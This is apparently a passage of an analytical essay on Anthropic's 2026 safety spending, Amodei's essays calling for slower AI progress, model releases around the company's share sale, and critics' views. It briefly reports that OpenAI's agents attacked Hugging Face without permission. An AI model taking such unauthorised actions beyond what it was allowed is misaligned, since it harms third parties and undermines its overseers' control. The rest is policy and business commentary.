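Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If safety had received 6% of that throughout, its share would have been very roughly $360 million, or 2% of revenue. But the $5.9 billion covers more than research, and the 6% may not be typical. The $360 million also excludes safety researchers' pay and the classifiers that check customers' requests, so total safety spending must have been higher.

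OpenAI's disputed 2023 pledge to its Superalignment team is not comparable, because it promised 20% of only the computing OpenAI had secured by then. Without regular figures from both companies, it is impossible to say whether either spends more on safety than an ordinary developer would. Anthropic has at least said it will publish its measurements regularly, and independent evaluators inside the company are to monitor them.

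Anthropic describes its public purpose more in terms of results than spending. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to publish annually, the company writes that cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If much of that work came through Project Glasswing, then a narrow release greatly benefited the public.

### A call to slow down, then Opus 5.5

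Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, six weeks before the public filing. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit" but that more prudence was now necessary. He argued that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

He had two main worries, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without permission. He proposed three steps:

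1. Developers would give independent evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, with government help where necessary.
3. Governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian countries.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. This step costs it little revenue, because it can still sell a model after an evaluator reports a danger. The second and third steps would slow down both Anthropic and its rivals.

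Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said the new model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5 while preserving its profit margin. thezvi considered it clearly the best model on sale and expected it to revive Anthropic's growth after the disappointing third quarter.

The release did not break a promise in the essay. Amodei had asked for slower improvement across the industry, and Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before the essay was published. Lowering the cost of each task also gives more people access without necessarily making the model more dangerous. Still, a company that leads the market raises the standard its rivals must meet, and Amodei had warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom".

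According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan depends on having AI help build better AI, and the company tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. Using AI to build better AI is close to the process Amodei wants to slow. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

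That appears to be the level at which the Responsible Scaling Policy's promise to delay could apply. But OpenAI is selling a comparable model, so Anthropic probably lacks the clear lead that would oblige it to wait, and the policy might do little to slow it.

### Critics and defenders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives and grants that his concern is real, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares amid talk of a $30 trillion market. A chief executive in that position has a conflict of interest even if he is sincere.

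A harsher view was that the essay was marketing for the share sale. Alberto reports this view in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* but prefers to take Amodei at his word. Calling for slower progress is an odd way to attract investors, who need revenue to triple, unless they expect an agreed slowdown to protect the leading companies from new competitors.

Altman supported the proposal and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk agreed with Amodei too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also leave the strongest models with a few developers and would not prevent accidents inside their laboratories.

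The strongest defence of Amodei is that he can compete while asking for an agreement without contradicting himself, because an agreement is the natural remedy for the prisoner's dilemma he saw among AI companies in 2022. But in 2022 he also held Claude back on his own. By 2026, powerful rivals were already on the market, which would make a pause by Anthropic less useful, and Anthropic faced computing bills of about $70 billion for the coming year. Either the rivals or the bills could explain why he would no longer wait alone.

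thezvi's main criticism of the prospectus is that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic did warn investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported. The warning has some legal use. A shareholder who bought after reading it would find it harder to complain that Anthropic had hidden the risk of a cautious decision. It does not commit Anthropic to making one.

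### Releases around the sale

On 9 November, the day before it set the price range for its shares, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that it promoted as faster and cheaper to use. Fable went on general sale, while Mythos was available only to organisations that had passed verification for cybersecurity or biomedical work. Anthropic thus kept the split between general and restricted access that it had introduced in June, even while it was seeking investors.

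That is only modest evidence of restraint, because a purely commercial company could easily have made the same choice. Opening Mythos to everyone might have impressed investors with a burst of new sales, but most customers could already buy nearly the same performance in Fable. A serious attack using an unrestricted model during the offering would also have badly hurt the share price.

On 30 November Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model "when something looks wrong". He set out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He also claimed that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

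thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost in the short term and sometimes doesn't, and that outside pressure sometimes forces its hand in ways that are hard to see. The delay of the first Claude and the refusal of the Pentagon's terms support Amodei's claim best, but both came before the company had public shareholders.

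Amodei also described how he spreads good practices to other companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. thezvi finds the method clever but notes that, as Amodei admits, a developer can lead a "race to the top" from second place. If so, Anthropic could let a rival release the strongest model first and still influence the industry. It would then need another reason to stay at the front, and the most obvious is that it has $900.9 billion of commitments to pay for.
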